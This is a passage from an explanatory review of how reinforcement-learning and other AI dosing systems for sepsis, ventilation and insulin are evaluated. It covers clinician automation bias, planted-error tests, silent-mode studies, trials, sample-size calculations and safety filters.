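A larger experiment measured doses instead of gaze. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to each prescribe for 16 patients on a computer. For each patient, the doctor saw no advice, other doctors' doses, an AI dose, or an AI dose with a list of the measurements behind it. Compared with no advice, the AI dose shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 mL per hour without the explanation and 85 mL per hour with it. Vasopressor doses shifted by 0.05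 micrograms per kg per minute with or without the explanation.

The explanation did not make the advice more persuasive. The researchers had not deliberately included unsafe doses, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations help doctors reject them. Doctors' ratings of the explanations did not predict how closely they followed the explained advice, so asking doctors whether explanations help is a poor way to find out.

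Sivaraman and colleagues also found a gap between clinicians' opinions and behaviour when they showed AI Clinician recommendations to 24 clinicians in 2023. Clinicians rated the software's effect on their confidence about one point higher on a seven-point scale when a recommendation came with an explanation based on the patient's measurements. But they chose the same treatment as the software about 42 per cent of the time with or without an explanation, compared with 33 per cent when they could not see its advice. Every participant saw the plain recommendation before the explained ones, so familiarity may account for some of the extra confidence. An explanation that makes clinicians more confident without improving their decisions could make a bad recommendation more dangerous.

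### Following part of the advice

The same study recorded what clinicians said as they worked through three cases with the software's advice, and found four patterns. Seven clinicians *ignored* the software throughout. Two *relied* on it for at least part of every decision. Three *considered* each recommendation as a whole, and deferred to it when they were unsure. The other twelve *negotiated*, for example by accepting the vasopressor but adding fluid, or by giving fluid now and postponing the vasopressor. They were more willing to accept a surprising recommendation for a patient who looked stable.

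Sivaraman and colleagues could not tell which of these compromises were mistakes, because no one knew the right treatment. They had deliberately chosen cases in which the software disagreed with most clinicians. Eleven participants mentioned wanting to gather more information at the bedside, for instance with an ultrasound scan, but the experiment did not allow this.

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) had experts rate the possible treatments in advance. Their software, which did not use reinforcement learning, found the 100 most similar moments in past patients' records and recommended the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. Under weighted importance sampling, the software scored higher than the clinicians overall but lower in three of the four groups of complex cases, though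 none of those three shortfalls was statistically significant.

The researchers gave 228 American critical-care physicians up to six complex cases, with 14 to 16 possible treatments in each. Five experts had scored every option without seeing the software's advice, and the top-scoring options counted as optimal. Each physician received one type of advice and also decided one case without advice.

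| Advice shown | Optimal choices | Expected if physicians had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than they would have by following it, often because they adapted poor advice, for example by keeping the recommended fluid and changing the vasopressor. When the advice was poor, plans one step away from it were much more likely to be optimal than plans further away. Of the seven participants who wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient, five had seen a single recommendation.

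However, none of the three groups did significantly better than physicians without advice. The group that scored 56.3 per cent came closest (p = 0.077). Physicians also chose exactly the recommended treatment in 26.8 per cent of decisions after seeing it, up from 8.0 per cent, and this increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. Lists of treatments to avoid could also do harm. When the list was poor, the share of physicians choosing a treatment on it fell from 15.5 to 4.1 per cent, even though some of those treatments were good.

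The share of optimal choices is also an incomplete measure of safety, because a suboptimal treatment is not necessarily dangerous. The experts' scale ran from "most likely harm the patient" to "most likely help the patient", so researchers could use the same design to count harmful choices. A safety test should make that count its main result.

### How much bad advice gets through

Clinicians correct a lot of bad advice, but the 83 per cent catch rate applies to glaring errors, and they miss subtler ones more often. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were always right, which built trust. When a later suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced readers and from 79.7 to 19.8 per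 cent among inexperienced readers.

General training in AI does not remove the problem. In the 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course diagnosed six written cases. Those given AI advice with planted errors in three of the cases scored 14 percentage points lower than those given error-free advice. Participants could ignore the software, but about 70 per cent consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

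Clinicians also accept wrong advice in practice. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease, cites a study of computer-read heart tracings. Clinicians accepted a mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases, and 10 per cent led to unnecessary drugs.

Even the rate from the simulation may not be good enough. The original AI Clinician made an unsafe recommendation in about 2 per cent of decisions, with an average of 14.4 decisions per patient. If clinicians let 17 per cent of these unsafe recommendations through, about one would get through for every 20 patients. This estimate is rough because some of those recommendations may have been reasonable, and the clinicians in the records made similar decisions about as often without any software. The rate could also be worse on a ward, because the experiments lasted about an hour or less and the participants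 knew that researchers were watching their decisions. A nurse who has accepted 200 sensible recommendations in a row may check the next one less carefully.

### Designing a test for a new system

The tester needs realistic patients and a panel of clinicians with no stake in the product. Before the test, the panel decides which doses would be acceptable or dangerous for each patient. For some patients, the tester then replaces the system's recommendation with a *planted error*.

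**The errors should vary in size.** If a patient needs about 3 units of insulin per hour, the planted recommendations might be 4.5, 6, 12 and 30 units per hour. Almost everyone will probably catch the 30. The test should find the largest error that clinicians often miss, because if an error of that size could injure someone, the software needs its own limit to stop it. Some planted doses should be too low, and some should be ordinary doses that are wrong for a reason missing from the software's data, such as a nurse having just disconnected the patient's feeding tube.

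Most of the recommendations in a test should be correct. The chest X-ray experiment *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* used 18 correct recommendations and 6 plausible wrong ones, without telling participants the proportion. A usable dosing system should make far fewer errors, so a longer test with rarer errors would be more realistic. The briefing should match the training that staff will receive. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93 per cent of participants who had been warned about AI errors later reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6 per cent of the others.

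The test should include some decisions made without advice, because clinicians sometimes choose a bad treatment unprompted, and those errors should not be attributed to the software. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), doctors' diagnoses matched the software's wrong suggestion 55.8 per cent of the time when they could see it and 38.8 per cent of the time when it was hidden. The difference was not statistically significant, and one of the researchers works for the company whose product was tested.

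Lyell and colleagues asked 120 senior medical students to prescribe from lists that each contained one planted error, such as a harmful dose. The students could look up every drug, and the researchers told them to double-check the software's alerts. When the software was wrong, it missed the planted error and flagged a safe drug instead.

| Alerts | Missed the planted error | Withheld a safe drug |
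|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Incorrect | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Suppose the alerts are correct for 90 per cent of patients, and students respond to them as they did in the experiment. They would miss the planted error for

0.9 × 8.3 + 0.1 × 77.8 = 15.3 per cent

of patients, far fewer than without alerts. But they would withhold a safe drug from

0.9 × 5.3 + 0.1 × 64.3 = 11.2 per cent,

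which is more than without alerts. A test that compared only correct with incorrect software could not show that the same product reduces one kind of harm and increases another.

**Test conditions should resemble the ward.** In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with AI. Wrong advice overturned correct estimates at a rate of about 7 per cent. A time limit did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Lyell and colleagues found no effect from interruptions, although they interrupted each task only once. Because this evidence is mixed, testers should randomly assign some cases to a tight time limit, with alarms and a second patient to look after. The participants should be the people who will use the system. In intensive care, doctors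 often set a target and nurses adjust the pump, so a test that includes only doctors may leave out the nurses, whose decisions may matter most.

**The main outcome should be the final prescription.** Researchers often measure the *weight of advice*:

(final dose − initial dose) ÷ (recommended dose − initial dose)

A weight of 0 means the clinician ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. Suppose a doctor plans to give 0.10 micrograms of noradrenaline per kg per minute, the software recommends 0.60, and the doctor settles on 0.20. The weight is only 0.2, and the doctor may sincerely report rejecting the advice, but the patient gets twice the planned dose. The tester should therefore count how many final doses fall in the range the panel called dangerous. Asking for an initial dose may also make clinicians less likely to follow unsafe advice, because they have to think first.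 If the real system will show its advice immediately, the test should do the same and compare the results with those of the group that got no advice.

The hospital should decide before the test what miss rate it would accept for each size of error. To be 95 per cent confident that the true miss rate is below 5 per cent, a tester needs at least 59 independent trials with no misses. Repeated trials with the same clinician provide less evidence because they are not fully independent. Override records from routine use cannot replace this test, because they do not show which accepted doses were wrong.

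If clinicians miss too many errors, a different display may help. In the 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with AI advice, half of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw the AI's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. Dosing software would need another source for this rating, and a green rating on a wrong dose could make clinicians less likely to question it. The tester should therefore repeat the planted-error test with the new display and include some errors that the rating fails to flag.

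## Silent running and trials in patients

After simulated ward rounds, in which the tester writes the patients' data, the team tests the software on data from real patients, usually in three stages. In *silent mode*, the software makes recommendations that the treating staff cannot see. A few clinicians then see its advice under close supervision. Finally, a randomised trial compares patients treated with and without it. Zhao recommends the same order, as far as the risk permits. The later stages expose more patients to the policy, so before each one the team should write down which results would let them continue and which would make them stop.

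### Silent mode

Silent running finds faults that tests on stored records miss. Researchers clean a database before they train on it, but on a ward a laboratory result may arrive late, in a different unit of measurement or not at all. A silent run also shows how often the policy would recommend something dangerous for the hospital's current patients.

The protocol *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)* describes such a study in several centres. The software recommends ventilator settings, using a conservative Q-learning policy that its developers trained in April 2025. A secure computer in each hospital receives patients' data and stores the recommendations without showing them to the treating clinicians. The protocol therefore states that no side effects are expected.

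Silent mode cannot show whether patients would do better under the policy. Suppose the policy recommends less fluid at noon and the doctor gives more. At four o'clock the software receives data from a patient who had the doctor's dose, and bases its next recommendation on that data. The study records many single recommendations that differ from ordinary care, but never a whole course of treatment under the policy, so it cannot detect harm that builds up over several of the policy's own doses. It also does not show how clinicians would respond to the advice.

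The AI Clinician's UK programme, sponsored by Imperial College London, began with a study called XP1. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, a copy of the study's registration, lists a planned enrolment of 15 patients in two NHS trusts (groups of public hospitals). According to MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of the next study's registration, the investigators showed batches of de-identified patient data to off-duty intensive-care clinicians. The investigators wanted to connect the software to live hospital records and check its safety in current British patients.

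Fifteen patients are enough to test a data connection but not to measure how often the advice is unsafe. If each patient has about 14 decisions and 2 per cent of recommendations are unsafe, as in the American records, the whole study would include about four unsafe recommendations. If none of the 15 patients received one, the true share of patients who would receive one could still be as high as 18 per cent.

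XP1 also excluded patients who were not receiving full active treatment, so the software was not judged on dying patients whose doctors had deliberately stopped vasopressors. In routine use, somebody would have to identify those patients and switch off the advice for them.

A team could reasonably move on from silent mode when these conditions hold:

- The essential data arrive on time for nearly every decision, including at night and at weekends.
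- Clinicians with no stake in the product have reviewed every recommendation that falls into one of the hazard scenarios.
- The upper confidence limit for unsafe recommendations, and not just the observed rate, is below the figure the hospital set.

If an unforeseen fault causes a dangerous recommendation, the team should stop, fix the fault and restart the count. The team also needs a rule for what reviewers do if they find a real danger in the data, such as a pump running at the wrong rate. Off-duty reviewers working with anonymised batches would find it hard to warn the ward in time.

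### Can clinicians tell the software from a colleague?

*Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* (Angeli Gazola, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) proposes a further check before bedside use. The paper's software, the AI ventilator assistant (AVA), advises on ventilated patients with sepsis and acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. AVA may not have been trained by reinforcement learning, but the same check would suit systems that were.

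The plan is to recruit 350 critical-care clinicians from six American hospitals and give each of them nine written cases. For each case, the clinician is randomly shown either AVA's treatment plan or what the patient's real clinicians did, and guesses which it was. AVA passes this "Clinician Turing Test" if the participants' accuracy is statistically equivalent to chance. A copy of the registration on Syfrah (2025) lists a start in December 2025 and a planned finish in May 2026. It lists no results, but it was last updated in February 2026, before the planned finish.

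Angeli Gazola and colleagues are too generous in expecting a pass to be a strong early sign of safety and appropriateness, because AVA could pass and still make rare but serious errors. If one AVA plan in 50 were dangerous, and clinicians recognised all of these as the software's but guessed on every other plan, their overall accuracy would be 50.5 per cent, which is hard to distinguish from chance. If all participants review the same nine cases, they also judge only nine AVA plans between them. Even if all nine were good, AVA could still produce dangerous plans for more than a quarter of patients.

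The test also favors policies that resemble current care, so a policy could pass despite copying doctors' bad habits, or fail because its plans look unusual even though they improve on that care. A written case can't show what happens when the software adjusts the ventilator repeatedly over three days.

The same participants will rate how safe and appropriate each plan is, and those ratings will probably be more useful than the guesses. *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* describes a more direct design. Ten clinicians each reviewed 80 patient encounters without knowing whether the diagnoses and orders came from software or the original clinician. They marked every item they disagreed with and listed anything missing.

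### Advice to a few clinicians

In the second stage, the treating clinicians see the system's recommendations and may act on them. Researchers use this stage to learn whether the system works in a busy unit, what clinicians do with the recommendations, and whether any patient comes close to harm. It includes too few patients to show a benefit.

The AI Clinician's study at this stage is XP2. The software is to run on dedicated bedside computers in four intensive care units, three at Imperial College Healthcare and one at University College London Hospitals. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* gives a planned total of 64 participants, including both doctors and patients. Only senior doctors will use the system, and the investigators plan to study nurses later.

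Most of the planned measurements are technical, such as how often the software fails to respond, how long it takes and which data are missing. At each use, the doctor also records whether the recommended dose seems appropriate, too high or too low, whether it will change the prescription, and whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give it. Festor and colleagues asked the last question in their simulated ward round, so the answers could show whether doctors are as cautious with real patients.

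The registration classifies XP2 as observational, but the advice changes a patient's treatment whenever a doctor alters a prescription because of it. The listed outcomes include doses, urine output and dialysis, but not deaths or episodes of low blood pressure, which a safety study of vasopressor advice ought to count.

Neither XP1 nor XP2 appears to have published results, so the public evidence on the field's best-known system still comes from past records and simulations, eight years after the 2018 paper. The registry copies list XP1 as enrolling and XP2 as not yet recruiting, although the XP2 entry describes XP1 in the past tense.

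A team at this stage should begin with one or two patients at a time and review every recommendation that a doctor followed. It should pause after any serious event that the advice could have contributed to. Before moving on, it needs to know how often doctors follow advice that differs from their own plan. If they almost never do, a trial would compare two groups receiving nearly the same care.

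### The Shanghai insulin trial

The most complete published validation sequence is for RL-DITR, a system that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained it on the records of 12,981 patients. One neural network learned to predict each patient's glucose, and a second learned to choose doses by trying them on the first. The training also penalised doses that differed from those clinicians had given, which kept the policy close to existing practice.

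The developers first compared the system's doses with those of 15 doctors for 40 past patients. The system's doses differed from an expert panel's by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior doctors. After a blinded review at another hospital, the developers installed the system at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai, where three endocrinologists judged 40 of its plans for 20 current patients.

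When the endocrinologists repeated that review at least two weeks later, they adopted 77.5 per cent of the plans, noticeably more than before. Wang and colleagues interpret the rise as growing trust. If the plans were the same ones, as the design suggests, the rise came from a change in the doctors rather than an improvement in the software. Their growing trust may be justified, but it may also be the beginning of automation bias.

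In the 2022 trial, sixteen patients with poorly controlled diabetes received doses from the system for up to five days. A doctor confirmed the regimen twice a day and could reject it. There was no control group, so the researchers compared the first 24 hours with the last.

| | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fingertip glucose (mg/dL) | 200 | 155 |
| Time at 70–180 mg/dL | 61.4% | 85.5% |
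| Time above 180 mg/dL | 37.5% | 13.6% |
| Time above 250 mg/dL | 10.6% | 0.9% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.2% | 1.3% |

Glucose improved considerably, but these patients had been admitted to a specialist ward to lower it, and they ate standard meals there. Doctors adjusting the insulin themselves would also have lowered it. The trial's sample size was based on an expected fall in average glucose of 2.5 mmol/L (45 mg/dL), from about 11, with adjustment by clinicians. With the software, it fell by the same amount, from 11.1 to 8.6. The trial therefore gives no reason to think the software did better than doctors would have.

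The hypoglycaemia results are reassuring but limited. Time below 70 mg/dL stayed at about 18 minutes a day while average glucose fell, and no patient had a severe episode, which the protocol defined as a reading below 40 mg/dL or a need for help from another person. With only 16 patients, the true risk of a severe episode could still be as high as 17 per cent. The trial also excluded people awaiting surgery and those with acute complications of diabetes, whose insulin needs can change quickly.

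Doctors adopted 90.2 per cent of the recommendations. The paper does not explain why they rejected the rest or what would have happened if they had accepted them. If the rejected doses included the dangerous ones, the good safety record is due as much to the doctors as to the software. A trial report should list each rejected dose, the reason for rejecting it and the dose the patient received.

### Brain stimulation and bladder training

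The insulin trial is one of three prospective human studies in the review by Frost and colleagues, and the only one that involved a drug. The three studies treated 36 people in total, and none had a separate control group.

*Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment* (Gao, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested the only closed-loop system of the three. Four patients had electrodes in the brain that deliver electrical pulses to reduce tremor and slowness of movement. Approved devices pulse at a fixed strength, which drains the battery and can impair speech. The learned policy adjusted the strength in real time based on the electrical activity the electrodes sensed.

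The patients used the policy only during monthly clinic visits. Between visits, the researchers retrained the candidate policies on all the data collected so far, estimated their returns by off-policy evaluation and chose the most promising one for the next visit. They measured movement and tremor and collected the patients' own ratings. The policy controlled symptoms about as well as constant stimulation and used significantly less energy.

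Gao and colleagues also report that their off-policy estimates accurately predicted and ranked the policies' results. Such checks against real patients are rare, and this one worked under favourable conditions, because the researchers had data from the same patients and devices and could vary the stimulation deliberately. Researchers working from sepsis records have neither advantage. A trial of four supervised patients cannot show whether the controller is safe at home for months.

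*Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone-based training programme given to 16 men who leaked urine after prostate surgery. The policy adjusted their pelvic-floor exercises, fluid intake and toilet intervals within set limits, and flagged cases for a clinician to review when its uncertainty was high. After three months, median leakage had fallen from 7 episodes a day to 4. This kind of incontinence often improves within a year of surgery anyway, so the software may have contributed little to the fall. Fan and colleagues describe the results as exploratory.

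### Randomised comparisons

A randomised trial assigns the software's advice at random, so sicker patients are about equally likely to be in either group. This removes the confounding by indication that undermines evaluations based on past records.

The closest thing to a trial of a learned dosing policy comes from the same Shanghai hospital. Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, randomised 149 patients with type 2 diabetes at three hospitals. For five days, software set the insulin doses for 75 patients, subject to a doctor's approval, and senior endocrinologists set them for the other 74. The report describes the software as machine learning and traces it to Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control*. The report never mentions reinforcement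 learning, so the trial should not count as evidence for RL-DITR.

The aim was to show *non-inferiority*, meaning that the software is not worse than the doctors by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was 6 percentage points of time at 70–180 mg/dL, or about 86 minutes a day. Patients on the software spent 76.4 per cent of the time in that range, against 73.6 per cent for patients treated by doctors. The 95 per cent interval for the difference ran from −2.7 to +8.0 points, so the software was non-inferior but was not shown to be better. Time between 54 and 70 mg/dL was similar (3.3 and 3.1 per cent), and neither group had a severe low.

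Doctors accepted 752 of the 760 recommendations, so the trial tested the software's doses almost unaltered, and its result is easier to interpret than the earlier study's. But doctors could have accepted so many because they checked each dose carefully and agreed with it, or because they had stopped checking. None of the 75 patients had a severe low, but with so few patients the true risk could still be up to about 4 per cent.

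The 2026 systematic review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* includes this trial alongside others of decision support and automatic pumps. "AI-assisted" covers many different methods, as the review cautions, so a good result for one does not validate a policy that learned its doses another way.

### How many patients a survival benefit takes

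A trial that measures deaths has to be much larger. For two groups of equal size, the number of patients in each is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the death rates without and with the software. The factor 7.85 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference (80 per cent *power*) at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If mortality falls from 22.5 to 20.5 per cent, then

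n = 7.85 × (0.1744 + 0.1630) ÷ 0.0004,

which is about 6,600 patients per group, or 13,200 in all. If it falls to 17.5 per cent, about 1,000 per group are enough. The smaller effect needs more than six times as many patients because the difference is squared.

The smaller effect is also more realistic. According to the XP1 registration, the AI Clinician could reduce deaths by an estimated 10 per cent in relative terms, which would lower mortality from 22.5 to about 20.3 per cent. A trial would need more than 10,000 patients to detect that reduction, whereas XP2 is planned to have 64 participants, including the doctors.

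Clinicians' behaviour can further raise the number of patients a trial needs. Suppose the policy would cut mortality by 5 percentage points if doctors always followed it, but they follow it for only half the patients who would benefit. The difference shrinks to 2.5 points, and the trial needs about 4,200 patients per group instead of 1,000. Doctors may also learn from the advice and treat control patients the same way. Randomising whole intensive care units avoids this, but patients in the same unit resemble each other, so each adds less information. With 100 patients per unit and a correlation of 0.01 between them, the trial needs about twice as many patients.

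An independent committee should review deaths and other serious events during the trial and stop it if harm crosses a limit fixed in advance. Even a successful trial tests only one version of the software in the participating hospitals. If 6,600 patients were treated on the software's advice and none suffered a particular injury, the true rate of that injury could still be 1 in 2,200.

Because of these numbers, researchers may be tempted to use *surrogate outcomes*, measurements that stand in for what matters to patients, such as blood pressure for survival. Ying and colleagues calculated that they needed only 142 patients, because every patient contributes a glucose result, whereas in a mortality trial most patients in both groups survive. Surrogate results are also available within days.

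A surrogate outcome is least convincing when it is close to the policy's reward. A system trained to keep glucose in range will probably do so, and a trial that measures only glucose control tests whether the optimisation worked but not whether the objective was right. Komorowski and colleagues had a similar concern about rewarding blood pressure.

Surrogate outcomes are still useful for some purposes. Severe hypoglycaemia is an injury in itself, and a small trial can reasonably stop early if glucose control deteriorates. A hospital that wants easier insulin dosing with no loss of glucose control could also accept the evidence from a trial like Ying's for similar patients. But a claim about survival in sepsis can only be tested by counting deaths.

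### Systems that keep learning

In most of these studies the policy stays fixed while patients use it, but some health messaging systems update theirs during use. Zhao credits HeartSteps, a phone programme that encourages physical activity, with helping to establish the *micro-randomised trial*. In such a trial, the system randomly sends or withholds a prompt several times a day, and researchers measure what the person does next. With five decisions a day for six weeks, the trial randomises each participant 210 times.

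A learning system changes the probability of each option as results come in. It might start by sending a prompt half the time, then send it more often on weekday evenings if people respond then. Designers can keep every probability between, say, 0.2 and 0.8, so that both choices keep occurring and analysts can still measure the prompt's effect. The software records the exact probability each time, so analysts know the denominator of the importance-sampling ratio, which they have to estimate for clinicians' decisions.

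Monitoring starts with that record. If the software logged a probability of 0.3 for 1,000 decisions, it should have sent about 300 prompts, give or take 28. A count of 360 would mean that the program is not sending prompts at the logged probability, and the team should pause the learning until they find out why.

The system also needs a *fallback rule* for when data are missing or the server fails, such as sending no prompt or returning to a fixed probability of sending one. The team should log every use of the fallback and limit how often it may occur. If the fallback makes a fifth of the decisions, the trial has tested a mixture of two policies. Failures may also cluster among people who have stopped using the phone, and Zhao warns against treating their silence as a neutral result. Zhao asks researchers to report the probabilities, the rules for when someone is available for a prompt,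 and the limits on how many prompts they receive.

With drugs, any experimenting would have to stay within a range of doses that clinicians consider equally acceptable for the patient. Gao and colleagues' approach is easier to supervise because the policy changes only between visits, and the team can check each new version before anyone uses it.

A reviewer should also establish whether a system experiments, since descriptions can be contradictory. Fan and colleagues write that their policy learned entirely from past data "without real-time exploration in patients", but they also describe a rule under which the system occasionally tries an alternative to the action it rates highest.

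### Reporting guidelines

Three guidelines set out what researchers should publish about such studies. SPIRIT-AI covers a trial's protocol, written before the trial begins. DECIDE-AI covers early evaluations, such as XP2, with a few clinicians, including how people used the system and what went wrong. CONSORT-AI covers the report of a finished randomised trial. The two trial guidelines extend older ones for all medical trials and add items specific to AI, including the software version, how the system handled poor or missing data, how its output contributed to clinical decisions, and an analysis of its errors.

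Researchers do not apply reporting guidelines consistently. Wang and colleagues supplied a CONSORT-AI checklist although their trial had no control group, while Ying and colleagues cited the general 2010 CONSORT guideline for their randomised trial. A completed checklist also doesn't make a study strong, because researchers can report every item for an uncontrolled trial and still be unable to show a benefit.

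For a learned dosing policy, the report should also give the reward, the time between decisions and any change to the policy during the study. It should state how often the advice differed from the clinician's own plan and give the outcomes of those patients separately, because the trial doesn't test the advice when both would have led to the same dose.

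## Limits, checks and monitoring in the hospital

Suppose a patient on an insulin drip has a glucose of 210 mg/dL. The pump is running at 3 units per hour and the right rate is 4, but the software is about to recommend 8 because of a fault that testing missed. Several barriers could still stop that dose, some built into the software and others older hospital checks on human mistakes. The same barriers also have to deal with a less obvious fault, in which the software recommends 20 per cent too much for every patient, or 4.8 units per hour for this one.

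### Limits inside the algorithm

The simplest restriction lets the policy choose only treatments that clinicians have often given to similar patients. For the AI Clinician, a treatment had to have been given at least six times in a patient state. This rules out untried treatments, but some of the remaining options may still be rare. In their reply to critics, Komorowski and colleagues reported that clinicians had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5 per cent of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, nearly a third of the total, they had chosen it 5 per cent of the time or less.

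A minimum number of cases is also weak evidence of safety. If six patients received a treatment and all survived, the true mortality could still be as high as 39 per cent. The sepsis benchmark that Alif and colleagues studied requires more than 20 cases, but even if all of 21 patients survived, the true mortality could still be 13 per cent. As Alif and colleagues point out, a rarely given treatment isn't necessarily unsafe. The AI Clinician's advice to give more fluid to patients with 20 litres of surplus passed its developers' test, so a permitted treatment may still be unsafe.

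An insulin policy with 140 kinds of input does not use a table of states in which developers can count cases, so they need a model that predicts what clinicians would do. The model's mistakes carry over to any limit based on it. Frost and Harris trained such a model. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.94 at recognising decisions to stop the infusion and 0.82 at recognising decisions to leave it unchanged.

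The largest single change on Frost and Harris's menu is 5 units per hour, which just allows the faulty recommendation to go from 3 to 8 units per hour. Three such increases in a row would take the pump from 3 to 18 units per hour, so the total rate also needs a cap.

#### Conservative learning

Conservative Q-learning lowers the predicted value of treatments that the records don't contain, as *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) explains. The usual method adds a penalty to the training error for each recorded decision:

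α × [ln Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here a is the treatment the patient received, the sum runs over every possible treatment a′, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are three doses with predicted values of 1, 1 and 3, and the patient received one of the doses valued at 1. With α = 1, the penalty is 2.24. It falls to 1.10 if training lowers the value of 3 to 1, so the penalty discourages high predicted values for doses the patient did not receive. Wang and colleagues also describe a "guarded" version, which adds a penalty for overestimating treatments with little support.

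Conservative Q-learning and implicit Q-learning make poorly supported treatments less likely without forbidding them. On the sepsis benchmark, Alif and colleagues found that 3.6 per cent of simulated patients received at least one rarely recorded treatment under conservative Q-learning, and 1.5 per cent under implicit Q-learning. An explicit ban reduced both figures to zero. The ban did not lower estimated survival, but the benchmark can't show how a ban would affect survival in a hospital, because the way it fills in missing data guarantees that the best permitted policy is also the best overall.

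Zhao warns that conservatism in the algorithm is "not a certificate of clinical safety". This conservatism offers little protection against the rate of 4.8 units, because clinicians have probably given many similar patients about that much.

#### Offering several doses

Software can also show every dose it rates about as highly as the best one, and let the clinician choose using facts the software lacks. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) introduced a way to learn these sets of doses, which include any dose whose predicted value is within a chosen margin, such as 5 per cent, of the best achievable value.

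The prediction has to assume that the clinician will pick the worst option in every later set. If it assumed the best option each time, a 5 per cent loss at each of 14 decisions could compound to 51 per cent.

Tang and colleagues tried this on the records of 20,940 patients with sepsis. With a 5 per cent margin, half of the states had more than one option, and healthier patients had more options than sicker ones. But the algorithm sometimes rated very high doses of both fluid and vasopressor as nearly equal to no treatment. The researchers suggest that these patients may have been so ill that either approach led to a similar outcome. Another possible explanation is that the records were insufficient to distinguish the effects of the two approaches. In either case, showing a doctor both options would not help. An insulin adviser could reasonably show "3.5 to 4.5 units", but if its options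 include both 0 and 8 units, it should show no dose and request a medical review.

#### Declining to advise

The software should also decline to recommend a treatment when essential data are missing or when it has learned from too few similar patients. *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support* (2025) describes a design that estimates the value of each treatment five times and measures how much the estimates differ by dividing their standard deviation by their average. Estimates of 39, 40, 41, 42 and 43 give about 4 per cent, while 10, 35, 35, 55 and 70, which have the same average, give about 55 per cent. Separate rules check for implausible vital signs, excessive doses, conflicting drugs and poor data, and switch to a conservative fallback if they find a problem.

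Agreement among the five estimates is only partly reassuring because they all come from the same records, so confounding can bias them in the same direction. The ratio also becomes unstable when the average is near zero, which can easily happen if the reward is +100 for survival and −100 for death.

The timing of a handover to a clinician also matters. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, proposed a system that compares handing over now with waiting until the next decision. If an insulin adviser hands over when glucose is 110 mg/dL and falling quickly, the nurse has time to act before it reaches an emergency level such as 55 mg/dL. The screen must also show clearly that the software has no advice, because a busy nurse could take a blank space to mean "no change needed".

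### A filter after the algorithm

A runtime filter is a separate program that checks each recommendation before anyone sees it. Clinicians write its rules, such as "no increase in insulin below 70 mg/dL" or "no increase of more than 2 units per hour without a doctor's review". The second rule would stop the recommendation of 8 units.

Any penalty in the reward can be outweighed if the policy overestimates a dose's benefit by enough, and the penalty that Festor and colleagues tried left most of the AI Clinician's unsafe recommendations in place. The filter removes the 8-unit option whatever its predicted value. It also applies while the patient is being treated, whereas a penalty applies only during training.

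Zhang and Mi (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, combined the two methods. They took four rules from the 2021 international sepsis guidelines and used penalties during training, with weights that the algorithm adjusted as it learned. The resulting policy broke the rules at a rate of 22.88 per cent, the lowest of all the methods they compared. A filter then cut the rate to 0.41 per cent and changed about 21 per cent of the policy's decisions. (That is a reduction of 98.2 per cent, although the abstract gives 97.2.)

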